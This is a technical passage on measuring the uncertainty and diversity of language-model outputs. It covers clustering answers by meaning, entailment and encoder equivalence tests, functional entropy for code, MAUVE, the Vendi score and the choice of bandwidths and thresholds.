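| 105 m | {100, 105, 110} | 0 | 0 |
| 110 m | {100} and {105, 110} | 0.64 | 0.69 |

If 105 comes first, it represents the cluster and both other answers join it. If 100 comes first, 110 fails the comparison and starts its own cluster, whether it comes before or after 105. The four orders that begin with 100 or 110 give a count entropy of 0.64 nats, and the two that begin with 105 give zero.

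A researcher can remove the dependence on order by testing every pair and fixing a rule for conflicts, but choosing the rule also means choosing a resolution. Merging every chain of matches always puts the three depths in one cluster. Requiring all members of a cluster to match each other always gives two clusters and a count entropy of 0.64, although 105 could join either neighbour.

Bouchard and colleagues tested how much order matters for programs written by language models. They took 100 problems in each of two programming languages, reshuffled the sampled programs ten times, and recomputed the scores for two models. They compared the runs by AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks wrong answers above right ones (0.5 is chance). The AUROC of entropy varied by 2 to 5 percentage points across the ten runs. The AUROC of a simpler score, the share of samples that match the original answer,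 varied by 2 to 6 points even though that score doesn't depend on order. Most of the variation could come from the language model that judged equivalence, which did not always give the same result for the same pair. Order therefore seems to have little effect on error detection, but it may still change the entropy of an individual question.

### Strictness in place of bin width

A stricter equivalence test separates more answers, so it usually produces more clusters and a higher entropy. If each strict cluster lies inside a single loose cluster, then by the chain rule the entropy of the strict clustering is at least as high as that of the loose one.

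However, greedy clusters are not always nested, so a looser test can raise the entropy. Suppose four answers about the lake arrive in the order 100, 109, 106 and 111 metres. With a tolerance of 5 metres, 106 and 111 both join 109, which gives clusters of one and three members and an entropy of 0.56 nats. With a tolerance of 6 metres, 106 also matches 100 and joins it if the procedure tries the oldest cluster first. The clusters now have two members each, and the entropy is 0.69 nats. Widening the bins on a number line can also raise the entropy when the bins are not nested.

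Bin-width rules cannot be applied to answers grouped by meaning. Scott's rule needs a standard deviation and the Freedman-Diaconis rule needs quartiles, but answers such as "coffee", "green tea" and "black tea" have no order or spread. Both rules also narrow the bins as the sample grows, but whether two answers mean the same thing does not depend on sample size. Clusters, like other labels, have no width, so entropies from a strict and a loose test of whether answers share a meaning cannot be converted to a common scale.

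### Why entailment models split and sentence encoders merge

The two most common kinds of equivalence test make errors in opposite directions. Hoche and colleagues measured these errors on pairs of answers to factual questions. They built some pairs from answers that a language model had judged correct, so that both gave the right fact. They built others by changing only the key fact in a correct answer.

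An entailment model gave low scores to pairs of correct answers when one was much longer than the other. Hoche and colleagues paired the shortest correct answer with the longest for each of 1,000 questions. The entailment probability, averaged over both directions and all pairs, was only 0.29. General sentence encoders, which compare the embeddings of two texts, gave high scores to contradictory sentences. Average similarity was 0.91 for contradictory pairs that shared their topic and nearly all their words, such as "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin and published in 1859" and the same sentence with Alfred Wallace as the author.

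| Pair | Same fact? | Entailment model | General encoder | Encoder trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | 0.29 | not reported | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare answer | Yes | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Correct sentence and one with the fact changed | No | not reported | 0.91 | 0.45 |

The second row shows that encoders can also split answers that mean the same thing. A general encoder rated "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris" as much less similar than two sentences that contradict each other. No threshold on its scores could both group most pairs of the first kind and separate most contradictory pairs.

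Some of the entailment model's apparent errors come from a disagreement about what "equivalent" means. "Charles Darwin" does not entail "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859", because the longer answer adds a date, so the two answers are not equivalent under two-way entailment. Hoche and colleagues want to count answers as equivalent if they give the same fact in reply to the question, which produces a coarser partition. Each of their pairs also consisted of the shortest and longest of 20 answers, so 0.29 does not describe a typical pair.

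Answer length can still distort a comparison between models. If one model always replies with a bare name and another alternates between names and full sentences, an entailment test may give the second model a higher entropy even when both are equally certain. Asking for brief answers reduces the problem. McCabe and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", whereas Hoche and colleagues deliberately set no limit on length.

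Hoche and colleagues then trained their own encoder, which reads the question alongside each answer. They sampled ten answers from Llama 3.1 to each of 3,160 questions and had another model mark each answer as correct or incorrect. They trained the encoder to place two correct answers to a question closer together than a correct and an incorrect one. Because the correct and incorrect answers were to the same question, they usually shared a topic and phrasing, so the encoder had to tell them apart by the facts they stated.

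They put the new encoder into seven existing uncertainty scores and tested them on 18 combinations of model and question set, none of which had been used in training. It improved 120 of the 126 results. The mean AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73. The best variant, which calculates entropy directly from the similarities without forming clusters, reached 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest baseline. On one set of questions taken from web searches, semantic entropy with the entailment model had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance, and the new encoder raised it to 0.72.

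These results are strong evidence that the equivalence test matters for detecting wrong answers. They do not show that the encoder is good for measuring diversity, because its training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This assumption is reasonable for "What is the capital of France?" but false for "Name a piece by Beethoven", which has several hundred correct answers. The encoder might therefore merge answers that a study of diversity needs to count separately.

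### Grouping programs by what they do

Entailment models tend to merge computer programs that should be in separate clusters. Bouchard and colleagues sampled programs from five models for 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL, with one original answer and ten further samples per problem. An entailment model put all eleven programs in a single cluster for more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems. The entropy was therefore zero for those problems, whether or not the programs did the same thing.

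Their alternative, functional entropy, replaces the entailment test with a prompt that asks a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether two programs are functionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same outputs for the same inputs. The greedy procedure and the entropy formula stay the same. Functional equivalence is undecidable in general, so no algorithm, including a language model, can judge every pair of programs correctly.

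The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models for detecting programs that fail their tests. The middle column covers both the entropy of the entailment clusters and a score based on the number of clusters.

| Language | Entailment clusters | Functional entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.50–0.53, with one model at 0.74 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Java | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.70 |
| SQL | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 |

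Functional entropy or one of two related scores based on the same judgements had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. Their advantage was smallest in Java, where a measure of shared syntax did about as well.

Unlike ordinary text, code can be run to check the clusters. In Python, 96% of the clusters with more than one member contained only programs with identical outputs on the tests. In SQL the figure was 93% to 97%, but Bouchard and colleagues could compare only whether queries passed or failed, and two queries can fail for different reasons. False merges were therefore rare, as far as the tests could detect them.

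False splits were more common. Bouchard and colleagues grouped programs with identical test outputs and counted those that the judge had placed outside their group's largest cluster. These made up 10% of programs for the strongest model in Python and 18% for the weakest. In SQL, where they treated all correct queries as equivalent, the figures were 45% and 42%. These figures are upper bounds on false splits, since programs that agree on every test may differ on other inputs.

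The wording of the prompts may have contributed to the difference between languages. The Python prompt allows "minor variations in edge case handling", whereas the SQL prompt requires the judge to treat two queries as different if any valid database would give different results. The SQL prompt therefore sets a higher resolution, which the paper's entropy formula does not show.

Bouchard and colleagues regard false splits as the safer error because such splits overstate uncertainty. When entropy is used to measure diversity, however, false splits are simply an upward bias. Suppose all eleven programs do the same thing, but the judge puts two of them each in its own cluster. The entropy rises from zero to 0.60 nats, and the effective number from 1 to 1.8. Bouchard and colleagues convert the entropy to a confidence score by dividing it by ln 11 and subtracting the result from 1, so here the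 score would fall from 1 to 0.75.

### Checking clusters against known meanings

McCabe and colleagues compared several clustering methods with a human annotator's judgement. They used their POTATO questions, which have several correct answers each, and collected 100 replies per question from GPT-4o-mini. The annotator sorted the replies into classes by meaning. The table covers the questions for which the annotator found more than one class.

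Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs that the method and the annotator both group together or both keep apart. Normalised mutual information runs from 0, when the clusters are unrelated to the human classes, to 1, when they match exactly. DBSCAN groups embeddings that lie within a chosen radius of one another, and a larger radius gives broader clusters.

| Method | Pairwise agreement | Normalised mutual information |
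|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, NLI model | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Two-way entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.27 |

Entailment did somewhat better than embeddings on these short answers, though embeddings came close with a well-chosen radius. Increasing the radius from 0.05 to 0.15 cut the mutual information by more than half, so a radius copied from another study could easily produce poor clusters.

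Pairwise agreement can be high even when the entropy is badly wrong. Suppose 100 answers fall into 20 classes of five. Only 200 of the 4,950 pairs belong together, so a method that puts every answer in its own cluster still agrees with the annotator on 96% of pairs. It gives an entropy of ln 100 (4.61 nats) instead of ln 20 (3.00 nats). Reporting false merges and false splits separately is more informative.

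Liu did this in a simulation with known answers. Each text was a sentence listing a person's hobbies, and two texts had the same meaning if they contained the same hobbies in any order. Liu used six language models to judge which pairs matched, then applied spectral clustering, which treats each match as a link in a network and divides the texts into groups with many links within groups and few between them. The table covers texts from three classes with shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the true entropy is 1.03 nats. The last column is the average error over ten runs, for samples of 30, 50 and 70 texts.

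| Judge | True matches found | Different pairs wrongly matched | Average entropy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17% | 0% | 0.36–0.49 |
| Ministral | 99% | 77% | 0.13–0.27 |
| Phi-3.5 | 67% | 1% | 0.07–0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 7% | 0.00–0.06 |

Phi-3.5 missed a third of the true matches, yet the entropy was nearly right because spectral clustering uses all the pairs. If the link between two texts is missing, both are usually still linked to many of the same other texts. Across all six judges, the error was generally small when the rate of true matches exceeded the rate of false ones by more than about 40 percentage points. The greedy procedure lacks this redundancy, so a single missed match with a representative can create a new cluster.

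However, spectral clustering takes the number of clusters, K, as an input. Liu assumes in the theory that K is known and suggests estimating it by cross-validation when it isn't. The entropy of K clusters cannot exceed ln K, so setting K by hand replaces the choice of a threshold with an equally important choice.

### A good error detector can give a wrong entropy

Many papers justify a clustering threshold by its AUROC. This is a sound way to build an error detector, but AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. If an overly strict test split every meaning into two equal clusters, every entropy would rise by ln 2 and every effective number would double, but the ranking and the AUROC would not change.

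The threshold tests in Hoche and colleagues' appendix show that a threshold that improves detection can distort the measured entropy of the meanings. With their trained encoder, two answers share a cluster if their similarity is above the threshold. The mean AUROC of the count-based entropy rose from 0.66 at a threshold of 0.3 to 0.72 at 0.5 and 0.75 at 0.7, the strictest setting they tried, so a researcher who tuned for AUROC would choose 0.7 or higher. But the same encoder gave a full sentence and a bare answer stating the same fact an average similarity of only 0.57, so a threshold of 0.7 would probably separate many such pairs. Splitting them might even help detection, if wording varies more when the model is unsure, but it would still be an error in measuring the entropy of the meanings.

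Hoche and colleagues kept a threshold of 0.5 for their main results, although they knew 0.7 scored better, because choosing a threshold on the evaluation data would have made the comparison unfair. This makes their main results more trustworthy, but 0.5 is a convention rather than a measured boundary between same and different meanings.

A stable AUROC does not validate a resolution either. In *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) grouped the tokens of a model's vocabulary into clusters of similar meaning. They compute an uncertainty score from a single answer. At each step, they add up the probabilities of all tokens in the chosen token's cluster, along with those that match the start of the remaining text. They then multiply the sums together and subtract the product from 1. Reducing the number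 of clusters from 16,000 to 8,000 changed the AUROC by at most 0.001 for any of six models on three question sets. An entropy over the same clusters might be less stable, because the score is not an entropy and AUROC measures only how well the score ranks answers.

### How to choose a threshold

Grouping answers by meaning starts with a definition of "the same" that suits the purpose of the measurement. One option is to treat two answers as the same if each entails the other. Liu suggests that a study of legal documents might group them by legal strategy instead. For open-ended writing, two versions may count as the same if a reader of one would gain nothing from the other. Annotators or a language model judge can apply the definition if they have written instructions with a few borderline examples.

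The researcher then needs labelled pairs from the task itself. The entailment models that split factual answers of different lengths also merged programs with different behaviour, so error rates from one kind of output are a poor guide to another. The pairs should come from every model in the comparison, because the models' answers differ in length and style. A random sample of pairs gives fair error rates. If the answers are diverse, the sample may contain few pairs with the same meaning, and the researcher can add more of these and calculate the two error rates separately. Extra pairs with similarities near the threshold help the researcher set it, but counting them would inflate the error rates.

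Each candidate threshold has a false-merge rate, the share of pairs with different meanings that the test joins, and a false-split rate, the share of pairs with the same meaning that it separates. Even low rates can have large effects because the greedy procedure makes many comparisons.

Suppose the test misses 10% of true matches, independently from pair to pair. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the nine later answers must all match the first to keep the entropy at zero. The chance of that is 0.9⁹, or 39%, so 61% of such samples get an entropy of at least 0.33 nats. Now suppose the test wrongly matches 5% of pairs with different meanings. An answer with a new meaning has a 37% chance of joining an existing cluster by mistake when it is compared with nine clusters, and a 92% chance with 50. More samples then add few new clusters, even if the model can produce many more meanings.

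False splits therefore cause the largest errors for a model whose answers have few meanings, making it look broader than it is, while false merges cause the largest errors for a model with many meanings, making it look narrower. A threshold that balances the two error rates on labelled pairs may not balance their effects on the entropy, so it is worth having annotators cluster all the answers to a few prompts and comparing the entropy of their clusters with the automatic estimate.

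The last check is to recompute the entropy of the same answers at several thresholds, which requires no new samples. If the entropy barely changes over the range where both error rates are low, the exact threshold does not matter much. But if it rises from 1.2 to 1.9 nats over thresholds that fit the labels about equally well, the effective number doubles from 3.3 to 6.7, and the labels support both values about equally. The author should report the whole range, along with the equivalence test, its prompt or threshold, and the two error rates.

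## Clusters and kernels in embedding space

No two long stories entail each other, so an entailment test would put every story in a class of its own. Researchers who study stories, essays or web pages therefore often measure how spread out the texts' embeddings are. Although embeddings have distances between them, an ordinary grid of bins won't work. Cutting each axis of a 768-dimensional space in half gives about 10^231 cells, and in Hall and Morton's analysis the bias of a histogram already dominates in three or more dimensions. Researchers instead group the embeddings into clusters, for which they must choose the number of clusters, or compare them with a kernel, for which they must usually choose a bandwidth.

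### The number of clusters as resolution

The usual clustering method is k-means. It starts with k centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The result is a partition, in which every text belongs to exactly one cluster, and k sets its resolution. The entropy of the cluster counts cannot exceed ln k, which is 2.30 nats for ten clusters and 6.21 for 500.

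A larger k usually raises the entropy. The chain rule doesn't guarantee this, because going from ten clusters to eleven can move all the boundaries, so the two partitions may not be nested. Estimating entropy over more clusters also requires more texts. With 5,000 texts in 500 clusters, the sampling bias is about 0.05 nats by the Miller-Madow formula. With 50 texts, most of the 500 clusters are empty and the entropy cannot exceed ln 50, or 3.91 nats.

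K-means returns k clusters whether or not the texts form k natural groups. If one model writes ten stories about the same lighthouse keeper and another writes ten on unrelated subjects, running k-means on each set separately with k = 5 may split both into five pairs, giving both models an effective number of 5. Shrinking all the distances in a set by the same factor leaves its k-means clusters unchanged, so their entropy doesn't measure the overall spread. Clustering all the texts together avoids this problem, which also arises when a researcher applies Scott's rule to each model separately.

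### MAUVE and its 500 clusters

The best-known use of k-means on language model outputs is MAUVE, a score for how closely a model's texts resemble human ones. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) sampled 5,000 continuations of web pages from each version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and compared them with the human originals. They embedded all the texts with a language model, clustered the human and machine texts together with k = 500, and calculated the proportion of each source's texts that fell in each cluster. These proportions form two probability distributions, P for the human texts and Q for the machine texts.

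MAUVE then measures the mismatch between P and Q in both directions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if a cluster contains texts from only one source, so the method compares P and Q with mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. The divergence of Q from R is large when the model writes things people rarely write, and the divergence of P from R is large when the model misses things people do write. As λ runs from 0 to 1, the points

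(exp(−c KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c KL(P‖R)))

trace a curve, where c is a scaling constant with a default of 5. MAUVE is the area under this curve. It equals 1 when P and Q are identical.

Finer clustering raises entropy but lowers this score. With a single cluster, P and Q are identical and every model scores 1. If every text has its own cluster, P and Q don't overlap, and the area is (5!)²/10!, or about 0.004. Two halves of the same human corpus would also score 0.004 at that resolution. Some published scores are not much higher. The largest GPT-2 scored 0.016 with greedy decoding, which tends to produce repetitive text, and 0.940 with a better sampling method.

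Pillutla and colleagues tested whether the choice of k = 500 mattered by varying k from 100 to 5,000. The ranking of the models and decoding methods hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 with the default ranking. They note that the MAUVE score itself can vary with the clustering method. The result supports using MAUVE to rank systems that differ as much as these, but it does not show that a score of 0.90 at one k is comparable with 0.90 at another.

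A later paper gives the theory behind the choice of k. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, analyse a close relative of MAUVE that averages the two divergences over all mixtures. They split its error into a statistical part, which comes from having only n texts, and a quantisation part, which comes from replacing texts with clusters. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the total is

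√(k/n) + k/n + 1/k

The first two terms grow with k and the last one shrinks. For large n, the k that minimizes the sum grows as n^(1/3), as does the number of bins under Scott's rule. Both calculations balance noise from narrow classes against error from wide ones.

The formula still can't replace the default, because nobody knows the missing constants for a particular pair of text distributions. If they were all 1, the best k for 5,000 texts would be about 25, a twentieth of the usual value. The 1/k term also applies only to a well-chosen partition, which the theory shows exists but k-means on embeddings may not find.

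### A poor approximation that agrees with people

MAUVE's clusters were meant to stand in for a comparison of the full distributions over texts. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, found that they do this badly. By the chain rule for divergences,

KL(texts) = KL(clusters) + KL(texts within clusters)

The last term cannot be negative, so the cluster divergence is never larger than the divergence between texts. The cluster divergence also does not measure any difference between two texts in the same cluster.

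Pimentel and colleagues checked the approximation on four sizes of GPT-2, which give an exact probability for any text they generate. Estimates from a simple model of five-word sequences correlated strongly with these probabilities, but estimates based on the share of texts in the same cluster correlated negatively with them for all four models.

They then compared both versions with human ratings of eight systems, which were the four models with two sampling methods each. They computed five divergences, including MAUVE's, from both clusters and text probabilities. All five agreed better with the ratings when computed from clusters, and two standard divergences did slightly better than MAUVE's own. MAUVE's success therefore comes mostly from the clusters, not from its special divergence. Eight systems from one model family is a small test, but the pattern held for ratings of how interesting,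 sensible and human-like the texts were.

Pimentel and colleagues tested what the clusters respond to by altering human texts and measuring the effect on the scores. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" made almost no difference, and the altered texts still scored better than GPT-2's best output on every cluster-based measure. Cutting texts to a third of their length, or swapping the first halves of different texts so that they no longer made sense, had a larger effect. The clusters are therefore fine enough to separate coherent from incoherent text but too coarse to detect missing articles.

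The differences that clusters capture also depend on the texts used to build them. When Pimentel and colleagues built clusters from general web pages, a text's cluster predicted whether a review was positive but predicted topic and author poorly. Clusters built from texts that differed mainly in topic or author did predict those things. A study that reuses existing clusters could therefore report low entropy for stories on many subjects, because the cluster boundaries follow some other difference. Increasing k would not necessarily fix this. Reading a few texts from each of the largest clusters is a quick way to check what the texts in each one have in common.

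### The Vendi score

Two similar texts can fall on opposite sides of a cluster boundary and count as entirely different, even though two less similar texts in the same cluster count as the same. A similarity kernel avoids this by giving each pair of texts a graded similarity between 0 and 1.

Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, turn these similarities into an effective number. For n texts, they put the similarities in an n × n table K, with 1s on the diagonal because every text is identical to itself. They divide K by n and compute its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which describe how the total similarity divides among independent directions. The eigenvalues of K/n add up to 1, so they can take the place of class probabilities:

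Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score is n if all n texts are completely dissimilar, because every eigenvalue is 1/n, and 1 if they are all identical, because one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0. When similarity is 1 within classes and 0 between them, the nonzero eigenvalues are the class shares, and the score equals the ordinary effective number from the plug-in estimate. For the ten hot drinks in classes of five, three and two, the score is 2.8.

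The formula needs a kernel whose tables never have negative eigenvalues, but a yes-or-no test of meaning can produce them. In the earlier lake-depth example, 105 metres matched both 100 and 110, but those two didn't match each other. The table for these three answers has eigenvalues of 2.41, 1 and −0.41. The logarithm of a negative number is not real, so the score is undefined.

A common choice that always works is the Gaussian kernel,

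similarity = exp(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the distance between two embeddings and σ is the bandwidth. For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues of K/2 are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The table gives the results for two texts at distance 1.

| Bandwidth σ | Similarity | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.004 | 0.502, 0.498 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.803, 0.197 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 0.946 | 0.973, 0.027 | 1.13 |

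Depending on the bandwidth, the same two texts can count as two or as little more than one. For n distinct texts, the score approaches n as the bandwidth shrinks to zero, and 1 as the bandwidth grows without limit.

Widening a Gaussian bandwidth never raises the Vendi score, whereas widening bins can raise the entropy if the partitions are not nested. The similarity matrix for a narrow bandwidth equals the matrix for a wide one multiplied, entry by entry, by a third Gaussian matrix. A theorem on such products shows that this multiplication either makes the eigenvalues more even or leaves them unchanged, so it cannot lower the score. A Gaussian kernel also doesn't require choosing a starting point, as bins do.

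Some researchers avoid choosing a bandwidth by using cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings, but this fixes the resolution without justifying it. A general encoder gave contradictory answers an average similarity of 0.91, at which two texts have a Vendi score of only 1.20. A Gaussian kernel would not solve the problem, because its bandwidth changes how quickly similarity falls with distance but not which pairs are closer.

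### Choosing a bandwidth

Ospanov and Farnia (2025), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, choose the bandwidth by eye so that the Vendi score separates the natural groups in the data. They observe that a narrow bandwidth counts redundant items as distinct, while a wide one makes the score level off almost immediately as the sample grows. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, a bandwidth of 60 gave nearly the same score for 100 images as for 1,000. Judging by eye leaves room for inconsistency, since they name 20 and 30 as values that inflate the count but use 30 in their main ImageNet experiment.

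Their choices also show that a bandwidth is meaningful only relative to an embedding. They used 35 for photographs of faces, 4 for videos, and 0.6 and 0.5 in two experiments on GPT-4's paragraphs about countries. Anyone who copies a bandwidth into a study with a different embedding is choosing the resolution more or less at random.

Choosing the bandwidth by stability makes the score reproducible but can still select the wrong scale. Under this rule, the researcher computes the score on repeated samples at several bandwidths and takes the smallest bandwidth at which the scores vary by less than, say, 0.01. At a bandwidth close to zero, every sample of n distinct texts scores n, so the scores don't vary at all. Taken literally, the rule would accept a bandwidth that treats every difference in wording as a new text, so in practice the result depends on where the search begins.

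The tolerance of 0.01 is also far stricter for diverse models, because it is 0.5% of a score of 2 but only about 0.003% of a score of 300. Larger samples usually vary less, which lets narrower bandwidths pass. If a researcher applies the rule to each model separately, a collapsed model may pass at a narrow bandwidth that raises its score, while a diverse model needs a wide one that lowers it.

The bandwidth rules of kernel density estimation, which set how widely the estimator smooths each answer, have a similar flaw. *Amortized Bandwidth Learning for Kernel Density Estimation under Logarithmic Score* (2026) proves that, for all four selectors it compares, multiplying every value by c multiplies the bandwidth by c. This is desirable for density estimation, since the choice of unit should not affect the shape of the curve. In the Vendi score, however, similarity depends only on the ratio of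 distance to bandwidth, d/σ, so a bandwidth that grows with the spread cancels any difference in overall spread between two models.

Many of these rules also narrow the bandwidth as the sample size N grows, typically in proportion to N^(−1/(p + 4)) in p dimensions. In 768 dimensions, going from 100 texts to 10,000 narrows the bandwidth by less than 1%, so these rules effectively set it to a constant multiple of the spread of the data.

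The median-distance rule, popular in machine learning, sets the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of texts. With only two texts, the median is the distance between them, so the similarity is always exp(−½), or 0.61, and the score is always 1.64, whether the texts are paraphrases of each other or cover unrelated subjects.

The rule also undercounts clear groups. If the texts form tight groups of equal size, all equally far apart, more than half of the pairs join texts from different groups. The median distance is then roughly the distance between groups, which gives texts in different groups a similarity of about 0.61.

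| Equally distinct groups | Vendi score with the median-distance rule |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 4.2 |

Setting the kernel bandwidth from the median pairwise distance can fail under mode collapse. If one text makes up more than 71% of a sample, more than half of the pairs are identical, because 0.71 squared is just over one half. The median distance is then zero, so the Gaussian formula divides by zero. The Freedman-Diaconis rule fails for a similar reason when a model repeats one number.

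Choosing a bandwidth requires outside evidence, such as labelled pairs like those used to set a clustering threshold. The researcher looks for a bandwidth that gives matching pairs a similarity near 1 and different pairs a similarity near 0. If the two kinds of pairs overlap in distance, no bandwidth will separate them and the embedding is unsuitable. Otherwise, the researcher can use the same bandwidth for all models and also report the score at half and twice that bandwidth.

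### A score that keeps rising

Like the plug-in entropy, the Vendi score of a small sample is too low on average. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, prove that the expected logarithm of the score, which is an entropy, never falls as the sample grows. Leaving out each of the n texts in turn gives n reduced samples. If each sample is described by the average contribution of its texts to the kernel, the description of the full sample is the average of the n reduced ones. Because entropy is concave, the entropy of the full sample is at least the average entropy of the reduced samples. A sample of n texts therefore has, on average, at least as high an entropy as a sample of n − 1.

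Farnia and colleagues connect this to the (K − 1)/(2N) bias behind the Miller-Madow correction. That correction doesn't apply directly, because a kernel has no occupied classes or singletons to count. They measured the score on images, where it was still rising at 20,000 samples, but the proof applies equally to text. Ospanov and Farnia saw the same growth when they used a Gaussian kernel on the GPT-4 paragraphs about countries. With cosine similarity the score levelled off, because the number of nonzero eigenvalues can't exceed the embedding's dimension.

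Using more samples soon becomes impractical because the calculation time grows roughly with the cube of the sample size. Ospanov and Farnia report 97 seconds for 10,000 samples and 1,868 seconds for 30,000. They propose a truncated Vendi score, which is the exponential of the entropy of the t largest eigenvalues after the same amount is added to each so that they sum to 1. They prove that a sample size proportional to t is enough to estimate this score for any kernel.

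The table shows their results for images from two generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL).

| Images | DALL-E 3, full | DALL-E 3, truncated | SDXL, full | SDXL, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 240 | 240 | 187 | 187 |
| 4,000 | 315 | 315 | 236 | 236 |
| 6,000 | 357 | 346 | 265 | 258 |
| 8,000 | 392 | 355 | 289 | 266 |

DALL-E 3 is more diverse than SDXL at every sample size when both models are scored on the same number of images. But comparing 2,000 images from DALL-E 3 (a score of 240) with 6,000 from SDXL (265) would make SDXL appear more diverse.

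Truncation makes the score stable by changing what it measures. The truncated score cannot exceed t, so t becomes another setting that limits resolution. Truncation has no effect when the sample has t texts or fewer, which is why the full and truncated scores agree in the first two rows. Ospanov and Farnia used t = 10,000 in their main experiments, which would have no effect with ten answers per prompt. Setting t to 3 would have an effect, but ten completely different answers would then score 3.

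Readers can also mistake a truncated score for a full one. Ospanov and Farnia show that two common shortcuts for computing the Vendi score approximate the truncated version. On the same 8,000 images from DALL-E 3, the full calculation gave 392 and the shortcuts gave 357 and 330.

Another option is to replace the entropy with the reciprocal of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This is the kernel version of the effective number defined as the reciprocal of the sum of the squared shares. It barely changed with sample size, going from 13.5 to 13.6 for DALL-E 3 while the Vendi score rose from 240 to 392. Rare outputs hardly affect it, which makes it stable but poorly suited to detecting whether a model has lost its rarer answers.

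### Separating the prompts from the model

Responses to different prompts differ partly because the prompts differ. In *Conditional Vendi Score*, Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2026) try to remove the prompts' contribution with a second kernel that compares the prompts. They multiply the similarity tables for the responses and the prompts entry by entry, compute the entropy of the result, and subtract the entropy of the prompts. The exponential of the difference is the conditional Vendi score.

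The test used 20,000 short stories from Llama 2 at each of four temperatures, with prompts covering ten genres. The score rose as expected, but only by 9%, from 45.4 at a temperature of 0.4 to 49.6 at 1.3.

The prompt kernel has its own bandwidth. If it is very wide, all prompts count as the same and the conditional score equals the ordinary Vendi score. If it is very narrow and each prompt has one story, both entropies equal ln n and the score is 1, however varied the stories are. Jalali and colleagues took their bandwidths from earlier papers, so the level of the score, about 45 to 50 effective stories, depends on values chosen for other data.

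### Kernels for semantic entropy

Two newer measures of uncertainty replace the hard clusters of semantic entropy with graded similarity. Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the same entropy of eigenvalues as the Vendi score. It starts from a network of sampled answers in which stronger entailment gives a stronger link. Under one of its kernels, the heat kernel, two answers are similar if heat spreading along the links for a time t would readily get from one to the other.

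The diffusion time t acts as the bandwidth. At t = 0 no heat has moved, so every answer counts as separate and the entropy of ten answers is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. As t grows without limit, heat spreads evenly through each connected group of answers. If the kernel table is rescaled to have 1s on its diagonal, the entropy approaches the plug-in entropy of those groups. For the ten hot drinks, with links only between answers that name the same drink, this limit is 1.03 nats. Adding even a weak link between green and black tea lowers it to 0.69 nats. Changing t alone can therefore move the result from the first table's row for separate wordings to its row for coffee and tea.

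The method links answers based on entailment, so it can use more information than a single yes-or-no judgment. If one answer implies another but not the reverse, the two can have a weaker link instead of going into separate clusters. But the user still has to choose the strength of that link and the heat kernel's diffusion time.

Semantic nearest-neighbour entropy, from 2025, borrows its idea from the nearest-neighbour estimators of differential entropy. With sᵢⱼ for the similarity of answers i and j, and each answer's similarity to itself included, the score is

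−(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)

An answer with many close neighbours has a large inner sum, which lowers the score. The setting τ determines how much more close neighbours count than distant ones. The score can be negative (it is −3.30 for ten identical answers when τ is 1), so it is not an entropy over classes and its exponential is not an effective number. The table shows how much higher the score is when the ten answers differ.

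| Similarity of every pair | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 1.51 | 2.30 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

At τ = 0.01, ten close paraphrases raise the entropy as much as ten unrelated answers do. At τ = 1, both raise it only slightly. A value in between may rank questions well by uncertainty, and a researcher can use labelled answers to tune τ for this, but the tuning would not show how many different answers a model can give.

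### Using many scales at once

Some methods compute a result at every scale instead of choosing one. The magnitude of a set of points comes from a table Z with entries exp(−td), where d is the distance between two points and t is the scale. Adding up all the entries of the inverse of Z gives the magnitude, which for two texts is

2/(1 + exp(−td))

The magnitude of a pair of texts depends on a scale factor t, which multiplies the distance between them. It rises from 1 at t = 0, where the texts count as one, towards 2 at large t. For two texts at distance 1, the magnitude is 1.05 at t = 0.1 and 1.46 at t = 1. A plot of magnitude against t shows the scales at which the texts separate.

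To compare models by a single number, however, a researcher has to summarise the curve, usually by the area under it, and so must choose a range of scales. The magnitude of these two texts averages 1.24 from t = 0 to 1 and 1.86 from t = 0 to 10. Ending the range where the magnitude reaches a fixed share of the number of texts brings back the problem of separate bandwidths, though it seems less arbitrary. With a share of 95%, the average is 1.56 for any two distinct texts, regardless of the distance between them.

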